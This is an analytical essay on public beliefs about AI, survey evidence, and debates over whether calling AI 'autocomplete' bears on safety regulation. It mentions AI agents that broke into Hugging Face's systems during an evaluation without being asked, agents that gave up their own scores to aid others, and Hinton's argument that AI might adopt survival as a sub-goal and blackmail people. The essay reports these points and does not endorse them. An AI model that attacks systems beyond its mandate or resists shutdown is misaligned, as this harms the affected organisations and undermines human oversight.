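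The researchers asked about "AI", though, and many people take that to mean something other than a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) asked 5,119 adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind, and only 29% named chatbots. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including "The Terminator", and 6% named generative AI or LLMs. The share naming chatbots was probably smaller in 2023, so the rarity of word prediction in the metaphors is weaker evidence about how people see ChatGPT than it seems.

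Over the period of the study, people's metaphors for AI became more human-like. More people described it as a teacher, a friend, an assistant or a god, and fewer as a computer, a search engine or a mirror. To measure the trend, Cheng and colleagues had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit a metaphor better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" is much more likely than "it is a teacher". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. They also compared the meaning of each metaphor with lists of warm and cold words, and found that warmth rose by 41%. Competence, measured the same way, fell by 8%.

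The scores for single answers are rough. The respondent who said that AI predicts the next word and has no understanding got a positive score for warmth, as did someone who wrote "It grinds my gears". The trend over thousands of answers is more trustworthy, and simple counts of comparisons to friends and computers show the same trend. But calling AI a teacher isn't the same as believing that it is somebody. Teachers, like reference librarians, know the answers, which may explain why the database was still the most popular explanation in 2025 even though comparisons to search engines declined in 2023 and 2024.

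People's metaphors for AI are associated with how far they trust it and how willing they are to use it. Age, gender, race, the date and how much people used AI explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and the three scores raised this to 21%. For willingness to use AI, the figure rose from 10% to 18%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. About four fifths of the variation remained unexplained. Trust is also different from support for regulation, since someone can trust AI and still want it regulated.

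### Does anyone think it has a mind?

The opposite of "just autocomplete" is the belief that AI has subjective experience. The best evidence on this belief is *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025), which reports a survey of 825 American adults, chosen to represent the population, and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The survey defined subjective experience as having a point of view from which one can, for example, see, hear, or feel pleasure and pain. It ran in May 2024, so the answers are about the AI of that time.

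Some respondents estimated the probability that AI with subjective experience would exist by a given date, and others estimated the date by which a given probability would be reached. The median member of the public put the chance that such AI already existed at 5%, and the median researcher put it at 1%. The averages were much higher, at 16% and 12%, because a minority in each group gave large numbers. The median chance that it would exist by 2034 was 30% for the public and 25% for researchers, and by 2100 it was 60% and 70%. The median chance that it would never exist was 25% for the public and 10% for researchers. The difference in timing between the two groups' forecasts wasn't statistically significant.

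*AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Colombatto and Fleming in which a majority of Americans were willing to grant LLMs some possibility of consciousness. This is consistent with the result above, because someone who puts the probability at 5% has granted some possibility. The same review cites work by Ladak and Caviola showing that people attribute far less sentience to AI systems than to living things.

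People who use chatbots every week often find the conversations a little human. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and asked the weekly users how human-like their conversations felt. About 45% said slightly, 36% moderately and 5% completely, while 12% said not at all. The sample came from Prolific, whose members probably spend more time online than most people. The question was also about how the conversations feel, and a person can find them human-like while knowing that a program is producing the words.

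*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports that 27% of about 4,000 American internet users screened in May 2026 used chatbots for emotional or social purposes. Among daily chatbot users, the figure was 66%. But confiding in a chatbot is weak evidence about what a person believes it to be. Weizenbaum saw people confide in ELIZA sixty years ago, though anyone who had seen its code would have known that its keyword matching was not a mind.

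In a June 2026 poll of registered voters, reported in The Center Square's *Poll*, 77% said that AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, and 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Among those under 30, 21% supported eligibility for rights or personhood. The low support for rights may be a sign that few voters think AI has feelings, but the question was about how to treat AI, and a voter could suspect that a chatbot has some inner life and still want humans in charge of it.

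People's beliefs about minds may shape what they expect AI to be able to do. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write a complex book. Among the researchers surveyed, no task got a majority for this view. So a person who has never heard of next-word prediction can still arrive at something like the ability claim, by reasoning that AI can't do the hard jobs because they require feeling and AI feels nothing. The public also agreed, by 59% to 14%, that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, which suggests that some people find AI that lacks it reassuring.

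In the same survey, 85% of the public agreed that AI developers should start putting safeguards in place now against potential harms, although the median respondent thought there was only a 5% chance that any existing AI felt anything. The statement didn't specify which harms, or who might suffer them.

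## Arguments for and against safety rules that start from the description

Some commentators who call AI autocomplete, or something close to it, want legislators to leave the leading AI developers alone, while others want them to regulate those companies immediately. Neither policy follows from the claim that a chatbot predicts text, so each writer has to add further premises, and these explain most of the disagreement.

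### "Math – code – computers"

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the case against frontier rules in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay of about 7,000 words. Rachel Shin (2023) reported in Fortune that he wrote it because he thought a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington. His argument against the fear of extinction runs roughly as follows:

1. AI is "math – code – computers", which people build, own, use and control.
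2. Animals and people have motives because billions of years of evolution primed them to compete for survival.
3. AI is not alive, so it has no goals, and it will no more come to life than a toaster will.
4. The idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is therefore a category error, and the people who believe it should not determine the law.

Andreessen does not call AI autocomplete, and he thinks it is far more capable than that word suggests. He defines AI as teaching computers to understand and produce knowledge much as people do, and he expects every child to have an AI tutor and military commanders to have AI advisers. His argument therefore relies only on the agency claim, which does not cover people who use AI to do harm. He agrees that AI will make things easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. If AI becomes as capable as he expects, that danger gives governments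 more reason to test models before release.

The argument that AI has no goals because it isn't alive also looks weaker than it did in 2023. The agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't alive, but they carried out an attack that nobody had asked for. Andreessen complained that people who feared extinction offered no testable hypothesis, which was reasonable at the time. Researchers can now test one part of the view of those who feared extinction, that AI systems sometimes pursue aims nobody set, and it has turned out to be true. That is still far from showing that AI will kill everyone.

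Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of Andreessen's essay, sees no plausible way for AI to kill us all, but he still calls Andreessen's reasoning a bait and switch. Andreessen describes AI as infinitely patient and compassionate when discussing its benefits, then a few pages later describes it as only code when discussing its dangers.

### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen also objects to who would gain from regulation. He uses an economic theory that reform movements bring together "Baptists" and "bootleggers". The names come from the prohibition of alcohol in the United States, which devout Baptists wanted for moral reasons and which made illegal sellers rich. In the AI debate, Andreessen casts the people who fear catastrophe as the Baptists. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation let a few government-approved companies form a cartel. He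 thinks the bootleggers usually win, and his example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says the same banks are now much larger.

Miles Saltiel, a former investment banker and senior fellow at the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, made a similar argument in Economic Affairs in autumn 2026. He writes that AI programs are, as everyone knows, "smart autocomplete". He thinks the heads of AI companies tell frightening stories to push governments into rules that will restrict competition, and that these stories also help justify the companies' share prices as Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public.

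The worry about incumbents would be just as strong if AI were extremely dangerous. Andreessen accepts this, saying that bootleggers exploit reform even when the Baptists are right. So the worry matters more for how legislators should design frontier rules than for whether AI needs them. A licence required of every developer would favour companies with large legal departments, while testing requirements that apply only above a high level of capability would fall mainly on the incumbents.

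The autocomplete premise also has little to do with the policies that Saltiel favours. He thinks it is meaningless to ask whether AI is intelligent, and he rates it between workmanlike and outstanding at programming, mathematics and law, where it helped him win a dispute. He doubts that AI could seize control of events soon, because it has no hands. He treats hacking as an addition to the "bad guys' toolkit" that calls for better security, such as disconnecting vital systems from public networks. The Hugging Face attack doesn't fit this view of hacking well, because no criminal was using the agents.

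He would still, in principle, restrict the devices through which AI could act on the physical world. He also can't rule out an accident in a Chinese AI project, which he compares to the theory that Covid escaped from Wuhan, and wants Britain to use its listening posts to watch for one.

### The companies as the danger

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. Three days later DAIR (2023), the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, published a reply from the researchers who wrote the parrot paper.

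DAIR's reply to the letter objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes people imagine a sentient being behind the text. People then trust the output too readily and blame the machine for what companies do. The reply listed harms that were already happening: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media was spreading, and power was concentrating in a few hands. It argued that these harms come from the people and corporations that deploy the systems, so the law should regulate them. Companies should make clear when media is synthetic, disclose their training data and model architectures, and answer for what their products put out. The reply also endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks on synthetic media, which its writers had proposed in 2021.

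The case for holding builders responsible for an AI system doesn't depend on the system having no mind. People are responsible for what their dogs do, even though dogs have minds. Most of these proposals would still make sense if AI turned out to have agency.

The case for dismissing the pause is easier to undermine, because treating the dangers of more powerful systems as imaginary relies on claims about both their abilities and their agency. The disclosure rules these critics want would also apply to the companies that build the largest models, including before deployment, so their demands aren't only about deployment.

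Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended the argument in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. In *VET*, a paper that classifies common stories about AI, the computer scientist Morris (2026) summarises the book as arguing that AI can never have the richness of human intellect and gives only an illusion of knowledge. Bender and Hanna prefer names such as "synthetic text-extruding machines". Morris sees an apparent conflict when such critics say both that AI is ineffective and that people may adopt it too quickly. But the two claims are consistent if the buyers are being conned, as the book's title suggests. An employer can replace staff with a system that does the job worse, and much of the harm then falls on customers.

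In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, now or in the near future. On that view, a law about "AI" in general would have no clear subject, and legislators would do better to regulate particular uses.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The dispute reached a much larger audience on 8 September 2026, when a researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He said the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to the Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*,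 he was optimistic that American labs could agree to limit the pace of development, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. In another post, reproduced in HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*, he said he thought the risk from present models was low. He was worried instead about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

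Hubinger is forecasting what later systems will do, so an accurate description of today's chatbots can't show whether he is right. A sceptic who starts from "it only predicts text" must also show that systems built this way can never become what Hubinger fears, which is a much harder claim to defend.

The Prospect essay about the episode defended a similar view, arguing that AI's real successes come from models that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. But the OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026 was general-purpose.

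The same essay calls AI's present dangers "very real", among them lost jobs, stolen intellectual property, energy-hungry data centres and the power that society's infatuation with AI gives the industry. The essayist also thinks malicious people could use AI to disrupt essential internet services, and perhaps to help build biological weapons, though that might be hard in practice. None of these dangers requires AI that could replace humanity. But testing before release, which is a frontier safety rule, is the obvious way to find out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon.

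A more scornful essay in Savage Minds holds that AI is "not intelligent at all" and that society is wrong to put it in charge of important decisions. In one example, a con artist posted false claims online that he played for the San Francisco 49ers, and a search engine's AI confirmed the story when his victims checked. The essay calls for legal limits on where companies and governments may use such systems, and cites the summer's break-ins as further proof that AI cannot follow basic instructions.

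That is a fair reading of the break-ins, though the essay wrongly describes OpenAI's agents as attacking the company that was evaluating them. OpenAI was running the evaluation itself. Limits on use probably would not have helped either, because the attack began in a developer's own tests, before anyone had put those agents to work in a hospital or a courtroom. Liability rules would apply to a case like that, but to prevent another, a government would have to regulate how developers test and contain their models. A writer who believes AI is stupid and unreliable has as much reason to support such regulation as one who believes it is brilliant.

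Some critics have changed their vocabulary because of AI agents. Eryk Salvaggio writes in *on flocks*, published in Cybernetic Forests, that he is "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" when he describes systems of agents, and he prefers his own phrase, "stochastic flocks".

Many in this camp also believe that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy at University College London whom Prospect quotes, fears that governments will build regulations around a "future fantasy" and give up on the technology they already have. The limited evidence on the public's attention counts against this view. Morris cites a 2025 study by Hoes and Gilardi which suggests that stories of doom make people more afraid of extinction without making them less concerned about AI's other risks. But legislators' time is more limited than the public's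 concern, so Stilgoe could still be right about parliaments.

### Warnings as marketing

Writers who agree on little else suspect that AI companies profit from predictions of catastrophe. Andreessen compared AI developers who voice such fears to Robert Oppenheimer, quoting John von Neumann's remark that some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin. From the left, Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin (*AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch*, 2026) that insiders who warn of extinction are really announcing that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. Bender told El Español (*Emily Bender, experta en IA*, 2026) that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia both present all-powerful machines as inevitable and imminent. She thinks the purpose is to get everyone to buy the product as soon as possible.

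Coxon's critics said much the same about him. In *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026), Kat Tenbarge described a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic" and pointed out that he had reportedly spent only weeks, or at most a few months, at Anthropic. Coxon had already denied in his thread that the warnings were a marketing stunt, and said many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he told Axios he had been at Anthropic for four months and employees' shares vest after six, so he gained nothing by raising the company's value. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to win would lead to.

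David Futrelle answers the charge more generally in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. He asks how an employee who denounces his company as he leaves can be advertising it. He sees some logic in the idea that frightening claims attract investors, but finds no clear evidence that they have helped the leading labs raise money. If the aim was to win over the public, the campaign is failing. In Pew's polling, the share of American adults who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026. In addition, outside investigators, not the companies, revealed many of the summer's hacking incidents.

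These replies defend Coxon better than they defend the companies. Giving up his shares suggests that he was sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, and a company can profit from a warning that is true. More importantly, critics who dismiss the warnings as marketing assume what the autocomplete argument is meant to prove, that the models are weaker than the companies say. They need separate evidence about what the models can do. The marketing charge is a good reason not to take the companies' word about their own models. Outsiders would then have to test the models, and a law requiring those tests would again be a frontier rule.

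Suspicion of the industry also affects how people see the politics of safety. Bender and Hanna devoted a November episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), to complaining that leading Democrats were growing closer to the tech industry and to "AI safety" grifters. Futrelle takes the danger from rogue agents seriously but is also unimpressed by the industry's proposals. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded to the uproar with a call to slow down, Futrelle noted that most of Amodei's proposed measures would be voluntary. This fits poorly with the theory that AI companies want regulation to shut out competitors, because voluntary measures don't bind them.

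### The charge of complacency

Kelsey Piper, whose experiment with GPT-2 was described earlier, argues in The Argument that the next-word description is harmful. She criticizes a June 2025 Atlantic article in which Tyler Austin Harper called AI a con. She classes the description as "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims about climate change that are rarely technically false but mislead well-informed readers. If the description were true, she writes, it would justify dismissing both Silicon Valley's hype and the warnings that AI might act against human interests. In her view, that makes it reassuring, but it leaves people, including those who want to oppose AI, less able to understand what is happening.

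One of Piper's readers replied that later training only shifts the probabilities, so an LLM is a next-token predictor at every stage. The reader is defending a claim about how LLMs work, while Piper mainly objects to what people infer from it, so both could be largely right. Piper also doesn't think a better description decides the policy. She sees reasons to believe that AI will never develop the kind of will that could conflict with humanity's, and reasons for people to call their congressman and demand action.

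The journalist Jesse Singal argues in *A Response To Critics Of My AI Article* that what matters most for the economy is whether AI can complete tasks competently, regardless of what goes on "under the hood". Osita Nwanevu objected that asking whether AI can reason is also asking whether it can be a doctor or only a tool for doctors. Nwanevu has a point, because knowing how a system works helps predict how it will handle untested cases. But when tests of the system's performance exist, they are better evidence than a general description of how it works.

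Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, disputes the agency claim. In an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he argues that an AI able to reason will realise that it can't achieve the goals people gave it if it ceases to exist. He says it will therefore create "the sub-goal of continuing to exist", and may blackmail people to protect itself. This answers Andreessen's premise about evolution, because the drive to survive would come from reasoning about another goal and wouldn't need an evolutionary history.

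Hinton also suspects that today's AI has some kind of awareness, a view that very few cognitive scientists share, according to Prospect, but his argument doesn't depend on AI being aware. It requires AI that is capable enough to make such plans and that pursues a goal steadily enough to act on them. The second condition is uncertain, since some of the Hugging Face agents gave up their own chances on an exercise to help the others.

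Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) summarises a January BBC interview in which Hinton said that people are not taking the dangers of AI seriously enough. He doesn't blame the phrase "just autocomplete" for this, and part of his complaint is the same as Bender's. Fortune (2026) reports that in March he warned that big technology companies were putting profits ahead of safety.

Morris comes closer to blaming the description. She argues that the kind of story told in *The AI Con* encourages people to ignore an important technology. She also argues that the milder view of AI as an ordinary technology, which will spread over decades as electricity did, risks making the public and policymakers complacent about how little time they have to prepare. Neither she nor Piper measures these effects. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their coauthors on the parrot paper are a counterexample, since they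 believe the description and have been demanding regulation since at least 2023.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent voice on AI safety, also replies to people who call AI a glorified autocomplete that humans are "just next-word predictors too" when they speak. The Prospect essayist counters that linguists would disagree. The comparison doesn't settle much about safety, since Saltiel also wonders whether his own brain works like autocomplete and remains calm about extinction.

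### Ability and regulation as separate questions

Morris's paper helps explain why the same description leads people in different directions. She sorts stories about AI by whether they present it as good or bad, how effective they say it is, and how fast they expect it to improve and spread. AI Doom and AI Hype both present the technology as powerful and fast-moving, but Doom presents it as bad and Hype as good. AI Denial, her name for the view in *The AI Con*, presents AI as bad but weak. Support for regulation isn't one of her dimensions and doesn't correspond to any of them. The table compares the beliefs of some writers in this section about AI's abilities with the rules they favour.

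| Writer | What AI can do | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Improve almost all mental work, very soon | Against new restrictions |
| Saltiel | Strong in closed fields such as programming, weak in the physical world | Suspects that rules will restrict competition |
| DAIR | Much less than the hype suggests | Disclosure, and accountability for companies |
| Savage Minds | Little, and unreliably | Legal limits on where AI is used |
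| Coxon | Superhuman hacking and more, soon | Agreed limits on pace, perhaps a temporary ban |

Andreessen and Coxon both expect extremely capable AI but want opposite things from governments. DAIR and Savage Minds think far less of the technology than Andreessen does but want more regulation of it.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used LLMs to extract the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and early 2026. They paired optimistic arguments about extinction with pessimistic ones, and 82% of the 9,182 pairs contradicted each other. For each contradiction, they looked for the premises on which the two sides disagreed. About 40% of these basic disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% were about forecasts, and 11% were about values. Only 19% were about present facts, although such facts made up 39% of the premises.

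As an example, the researchers compare Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the dangers are overstated, with Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. The two agree about the current state of the technology, and both consider extinction unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a failure. "It predicts the next word" is a claim about the current technology, and this evidence suggests that the two sides seldom disagree about such claims. The optimists repeatedly argued that there is no credible short-term path to superintelligence, and that AI lacks dangerous drives because people designed it. The second argument is close to Andreessen's.

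The guests on one technology podcast aren't typical of the public, or even of critics such as Bender. LLMs also classified the disagreements. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but that check covered the extraction, not the classification.

Koçak and colleagues also examined arguments about jobs. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. Altman isn't alarmed, because he expects AI to create other jobs and make society richer. Dalio wants governments to treat the change as an emergency because he doubts that the inequality it causes will correct itself.

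## Reasons people give for dismissing AI risk

When researchers asked some people who doubt that AI is dangerous to explain why, very few wrote that the technology is too simple to do much harm. Most people with these doubts have not thought about AI at length, unlike most commentators who call it autocomplete.

### A survey that asked for reasons

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities polled Americans about the statement, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a second Rethink Priorities survey, which asked 1,101 American adults recruited through Prolific whether they agreed with the statement and why. This time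 31.2% disagreed. The researchers did not weight the new sample to match the population, so the difference from 26% means little.

Lance Bush sorted by theme the explanations 342 people gave for disagreeing, and David Moss checked his work. An answer could count under several themes, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The last column of the table multiplies each share by 31.2% to show how common the reason was among everyone surveyed.

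| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | 11.2% |
| AI would not cause extinction | 23.4% | 7.3% |
| AI is not yet a threat | 21.6% | 6.7% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | 2.7% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% | 1.6% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | 0.9% |

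The most common objection was partly to the wording. Many people disliked seeing AI next to pandemics and nuclear war ("It's not nuclear war bad", one wrote), and others thought climate change was more urgent. Either answer is weak evidence of what the person thinks AI can do. Some of those who ruled out extinction named other dangers. One respondent was more afraid of governments using AI on their own people than of an AI going rogue.

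*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and separates objections about priority, such as the view that human-level AI is too far off to worry about, from technical objections about whether such AI is feasible and what risks it would bring. Among the people who disagreed with the CAIS statement, objections about priority were far more common than claims that AI is incapable.

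### The answers closest to "just autocomplete"

The 5.0% who said AI cannot cause harm were about 17 people, or 1.6% of the whole sample. Because the group is so small, sampling error alone could put the true share of the population anywhere from about 1% to 2.5%.

Even these respondents mostly did not argue from how language models work. Four of the five answers Moss quotes under this theme mention sentience, consciousness or emotion. One respondent thought AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because it feels nothing. This is the agency claim, but none of the quoted respondents tied it to next-word prediction. The respondent who came closest to Bender's argument compared AI to a tool that processes information faster without really understanding it.

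One respondent reasoned the way people in policy debates assume that anyone who sees AI as "just autocomplete" does. This person wrote that AI was nowhere near "free-thinking enough to be dangerous", so "the only necessary blocks" were tags for people who use it fraudulently. But a requirement to tag fraudulent users is a deployment rule, so the respondent's low opinion of the technology ruled out only some kinds of regulation.

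The researchers coded the answer that sounds most like the autocomplete description under a different theme, "not yet": "Maybe in a few years, but currently it's just taking information and rewriting it." Another respondent under that theme couldn't get Siri to take down text messages reliably. By my count, six of the 13 quoted "not yet" answers point to the weakness of current AI, and the rest mostly place the danger far in the future. Moss chose the quotations as illustrations, so the same proportion may not hold for all 74 or so answers, but the 1.6% figure clearly leaves out some people who think little of the technology.

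Adding the people who expect AI to stay under human control raises the total to at most 13.8% of those who disagreed, or about 4.3% of the sample, since some people may have given both reasons. Including them is generous, because many of their answers describe software unlike an LLM. A respondent who wrote that AI will "only do as programed" was thinking of software that follows instructions, as were the people who told Searchlight that ChatGPT uses a script. That respondent might feel less safe after learning how an LLM writes. Another thought companies control their AI because they can filter out illegal and sexual content. A third disagreed with the CAIS statement only on the condition that AI "is being regulated", which gives little reason to oppose regulation.

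Counting every "not yet" answer as well puts the share at no more than 35.4% of those who disagreed, or about 11% of the sample. The true share must be well below that, because many of those answers are about timing, not what AI can do. People who say "not yet" also allow that they may change their minds later. The respondent who gave AI "a few years" was writing in 2023, and by July 2026 OpenAI's agents were breaking into another company's computers.

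### Problems with taking the answers at face value

People give the reasons that come to mind, which may not be the ones that influenced them. Someone who thinks of ChatGPT as fancy autocomplete might still write about climate change, because the statement invited a comparison of threats and AI's weakness seemed too obvious to mention. Bush and Moss coded only what people wrote, not what it might imply, so they could not count unstated beliefs. This is the best reason to doubt that 1.6% is a good estimate of how many people dismiss AI risk because they think AI is simple.

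Moss warns that people may invent explanations afterwards for a reaction they don't fully understand. For example, someone who finds talk of extinction embarrassing may say "it's only a computer" because it sounds like a respectable objection. Moss adds that a judgement can have several causes, so a person who learned that their stated reason was wrong might still disagree. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by asking people whether AI merely predicts text and comparing their answers with their views on risk, but this would not show which belief came first.

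Half of those who disagreed were 30 or under. This younger half mentioned other priorities more often than the older half did (43.3% versus 27.8%). The older half more often denied that AI would cause extinction (28.4% versus 19.1%), though that difference was barely statistically significant. A sample that matched the age of the American public would therefore probably contain more denials and fewer mentions of climate change. The comparison was exploratory, and Moss recommends confirming it with a larger sample.

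The 23.4% who wrote that AI would not cause extinction are not 23.4% of the public. When a reader took the figure that way, Moss pointed to an earlier survey in which Rethink Priorities asked people for the probability of extinction from AI. In that survey, 13% put it at zero, around 30% gave a figure from 0 to 4%, and the median answer was 15%. Some people who think extinction very unlikely may still have agreed that reducing the risk should be a priority.

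People who disagreed with the statement did not necessarily oppose safety rules. One person who didn't believe in the extinction risk wanted AI "carefully used and monitored", and another who saw no large threat thought AI ethics was "definitely undervalued". Apart from the respondent who wanted only tags for fraudsters, the person quoted who came closest to opposing regulation wanted rules that weren't "overly strict", because AI can be used for good. That reason is closer to Andreessen's argument than to the autocomplete one.

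### What later surveys add

The answers date from 2023, when most people's experience of AI was a chatbot or a voice assistant. A repeat of the survey would be valuable now, but nobody seems to have published one. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* comes closest. In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 American adults to rate AI's risks for society, and 57% rated them high or very high while only 6% rated them low or very low. In half the sample, Pew asked the 1,515 people who had rated the risks high and the 119 who had rated them low to explain why in their own words, but it judged the second group too small to analyse.

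Another survey question provides indirect evidence that scepticism about AI's importance does not usually lead people to dismiss its dangers. Of those who had heard of AI, 22% (about 21% of all adults) thought people had made it "a bigger deal than it really is". Only 6% of adults rated the risks low, so at least 15% of adults, or roughly seven in ten of those who thought AI was overhyped, did not rate its risks low. Some of them may have been unsure about the risks, and others may have been thinking of exaggerated hopes instead of exaggerated fears.

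A low opinion of AI can also make people more worried. Pew Research Center found that 6% of those who rated the risks high gave as their main reason that AI is unproven or that they don't trust it, and 3% cited its mistakes. In Civiqs' poll *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), Americans explained in their own words how AI is unsafe, and the most common theme, at 21%, was misinformation and mistakes. One respondent complained that AI isn't really AI but "a machine designed to give answers that look right, not answers that are accurate". This is very close to the autocomplete description, and the respondent gave it as a reason for fear, as Bender and colleagues had in 2021. Civiqs excluded people who didn't think AI unsafe from its analysis, so the poll can't show how many others would use the same description to dismiss the danger.

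Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) recorded spoken answers from 1,087 American adults in March and April 2026 but did not break down the sceptics' reasons. A few respondents remarked, without prompting, that even the people building AI don't seem to feel in control of it. In 2023 some sceptics had taken comfort in believing that those people did feel in control.

The largest recent collection of open-ended answers is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, for which a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries in December 2025. The interviews asked, among other things, how AI could develop in ways that went against users' values. About 11% voiced no concern. They tended to call AI a neutral tool like electricity or the internet, or to trust that people would adapt to any problems. Both reasons are compatible with thinking AI is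 powerful. Electricity, for example, transformed the economy and can kill people, and governments regulate wiring closely. A slightly larger group, 11.7%, worried that AI was too restricted, and presumably thought it could do something useful.

These people had all found Claude worth using, and the interviewer asked about their hopes first, so anyone who considers AI a useless parrot was unlikely to take part. A 2025 Gallup survey of American adults avoids that problem. According to BetaNews' *Half of Americans think AI is a threat, the other half don't* (2025), 49% chose the view that AI is "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements", which people will learn to use to improve their lives. In the same poll, 59% expected AI to reduce the need for humans to do important or creative tasks. The two figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% of respondents both see AI as an ordinary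 technology and expect it to reduce the need for humans in important or creative work.

An October 2025 survey by Travis M., *What concerns people about AI?*, found little evidence that understanding AI makes people less concerned about it. It asked 403 Americans how much they knew about AI and how concerned they were about 16 possible problems, including superintelligence and job losses. Knowledge and average concern were almost unrelated (correlation −0.06, not statistically significant). Knowledge was self-reported, and only ten people called themselves experts, so the survey could easily have missed an effect among people who understand LLMs well.

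Films seem to frighten more people about AI than they reassure. Only about ten of the people who disagreed with the CAIS statement blamed science fiction for the fear of AI, but Pew's Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours that a notable share of open-ended answers about AI mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

The most common objection from 2023, that other threats are more serious than AI, still has plenty of support. When YouGov asked Americans in August 2025 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic, the same threats that Rethink Priorities' respondents compared with AI. Many people who think AI is dangerous still don't treat it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026, in which 27% thought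 AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% of all voters named it as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, a quarter of all voters, left AI off their list. Persuading people that AI is more than autocomplete would not, by itself, make it a higher priority for them.

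## Who supports safety rules, and what predicts support

Few Americans treat AI as a top priority, but a clear majority wants the government to regulate it more. In the Searchlight survey of 2,301 adults in August 2025, 28% knew that chatbots predict words. In the same survey, 67% worried more that the government would do too little about AI, and 12% that it would do too much. Asked about the pace of development, 62% wanted progress to continue with required safety testing.

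### What Americans tell pollsters

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. Its report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), found that 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 8% said too much and 26% said about the right amount. Majorities of both Democrats (77%) and Republicans (53%) said too little.

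The center asked again in June and July, interviewing mostly the same people, and its August topline report compares answers by AI use. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 71% said the government had done too little, against 63% of heavy users. That gap is within sampling error, though it was about the same size in the winter. Of the non-users, 54% expected AI's effect on the country over the next ten years to be negative, compared with 29% of heavy users. Heavy use therefore goes with much more hope about AI and only slightly less support for regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from a progressive polling project, found a similar pattern in October 2026. In that poll, 66% of Americans supported more regulation, as did 62% of frequent users and 57% of people who said they love the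 technology.

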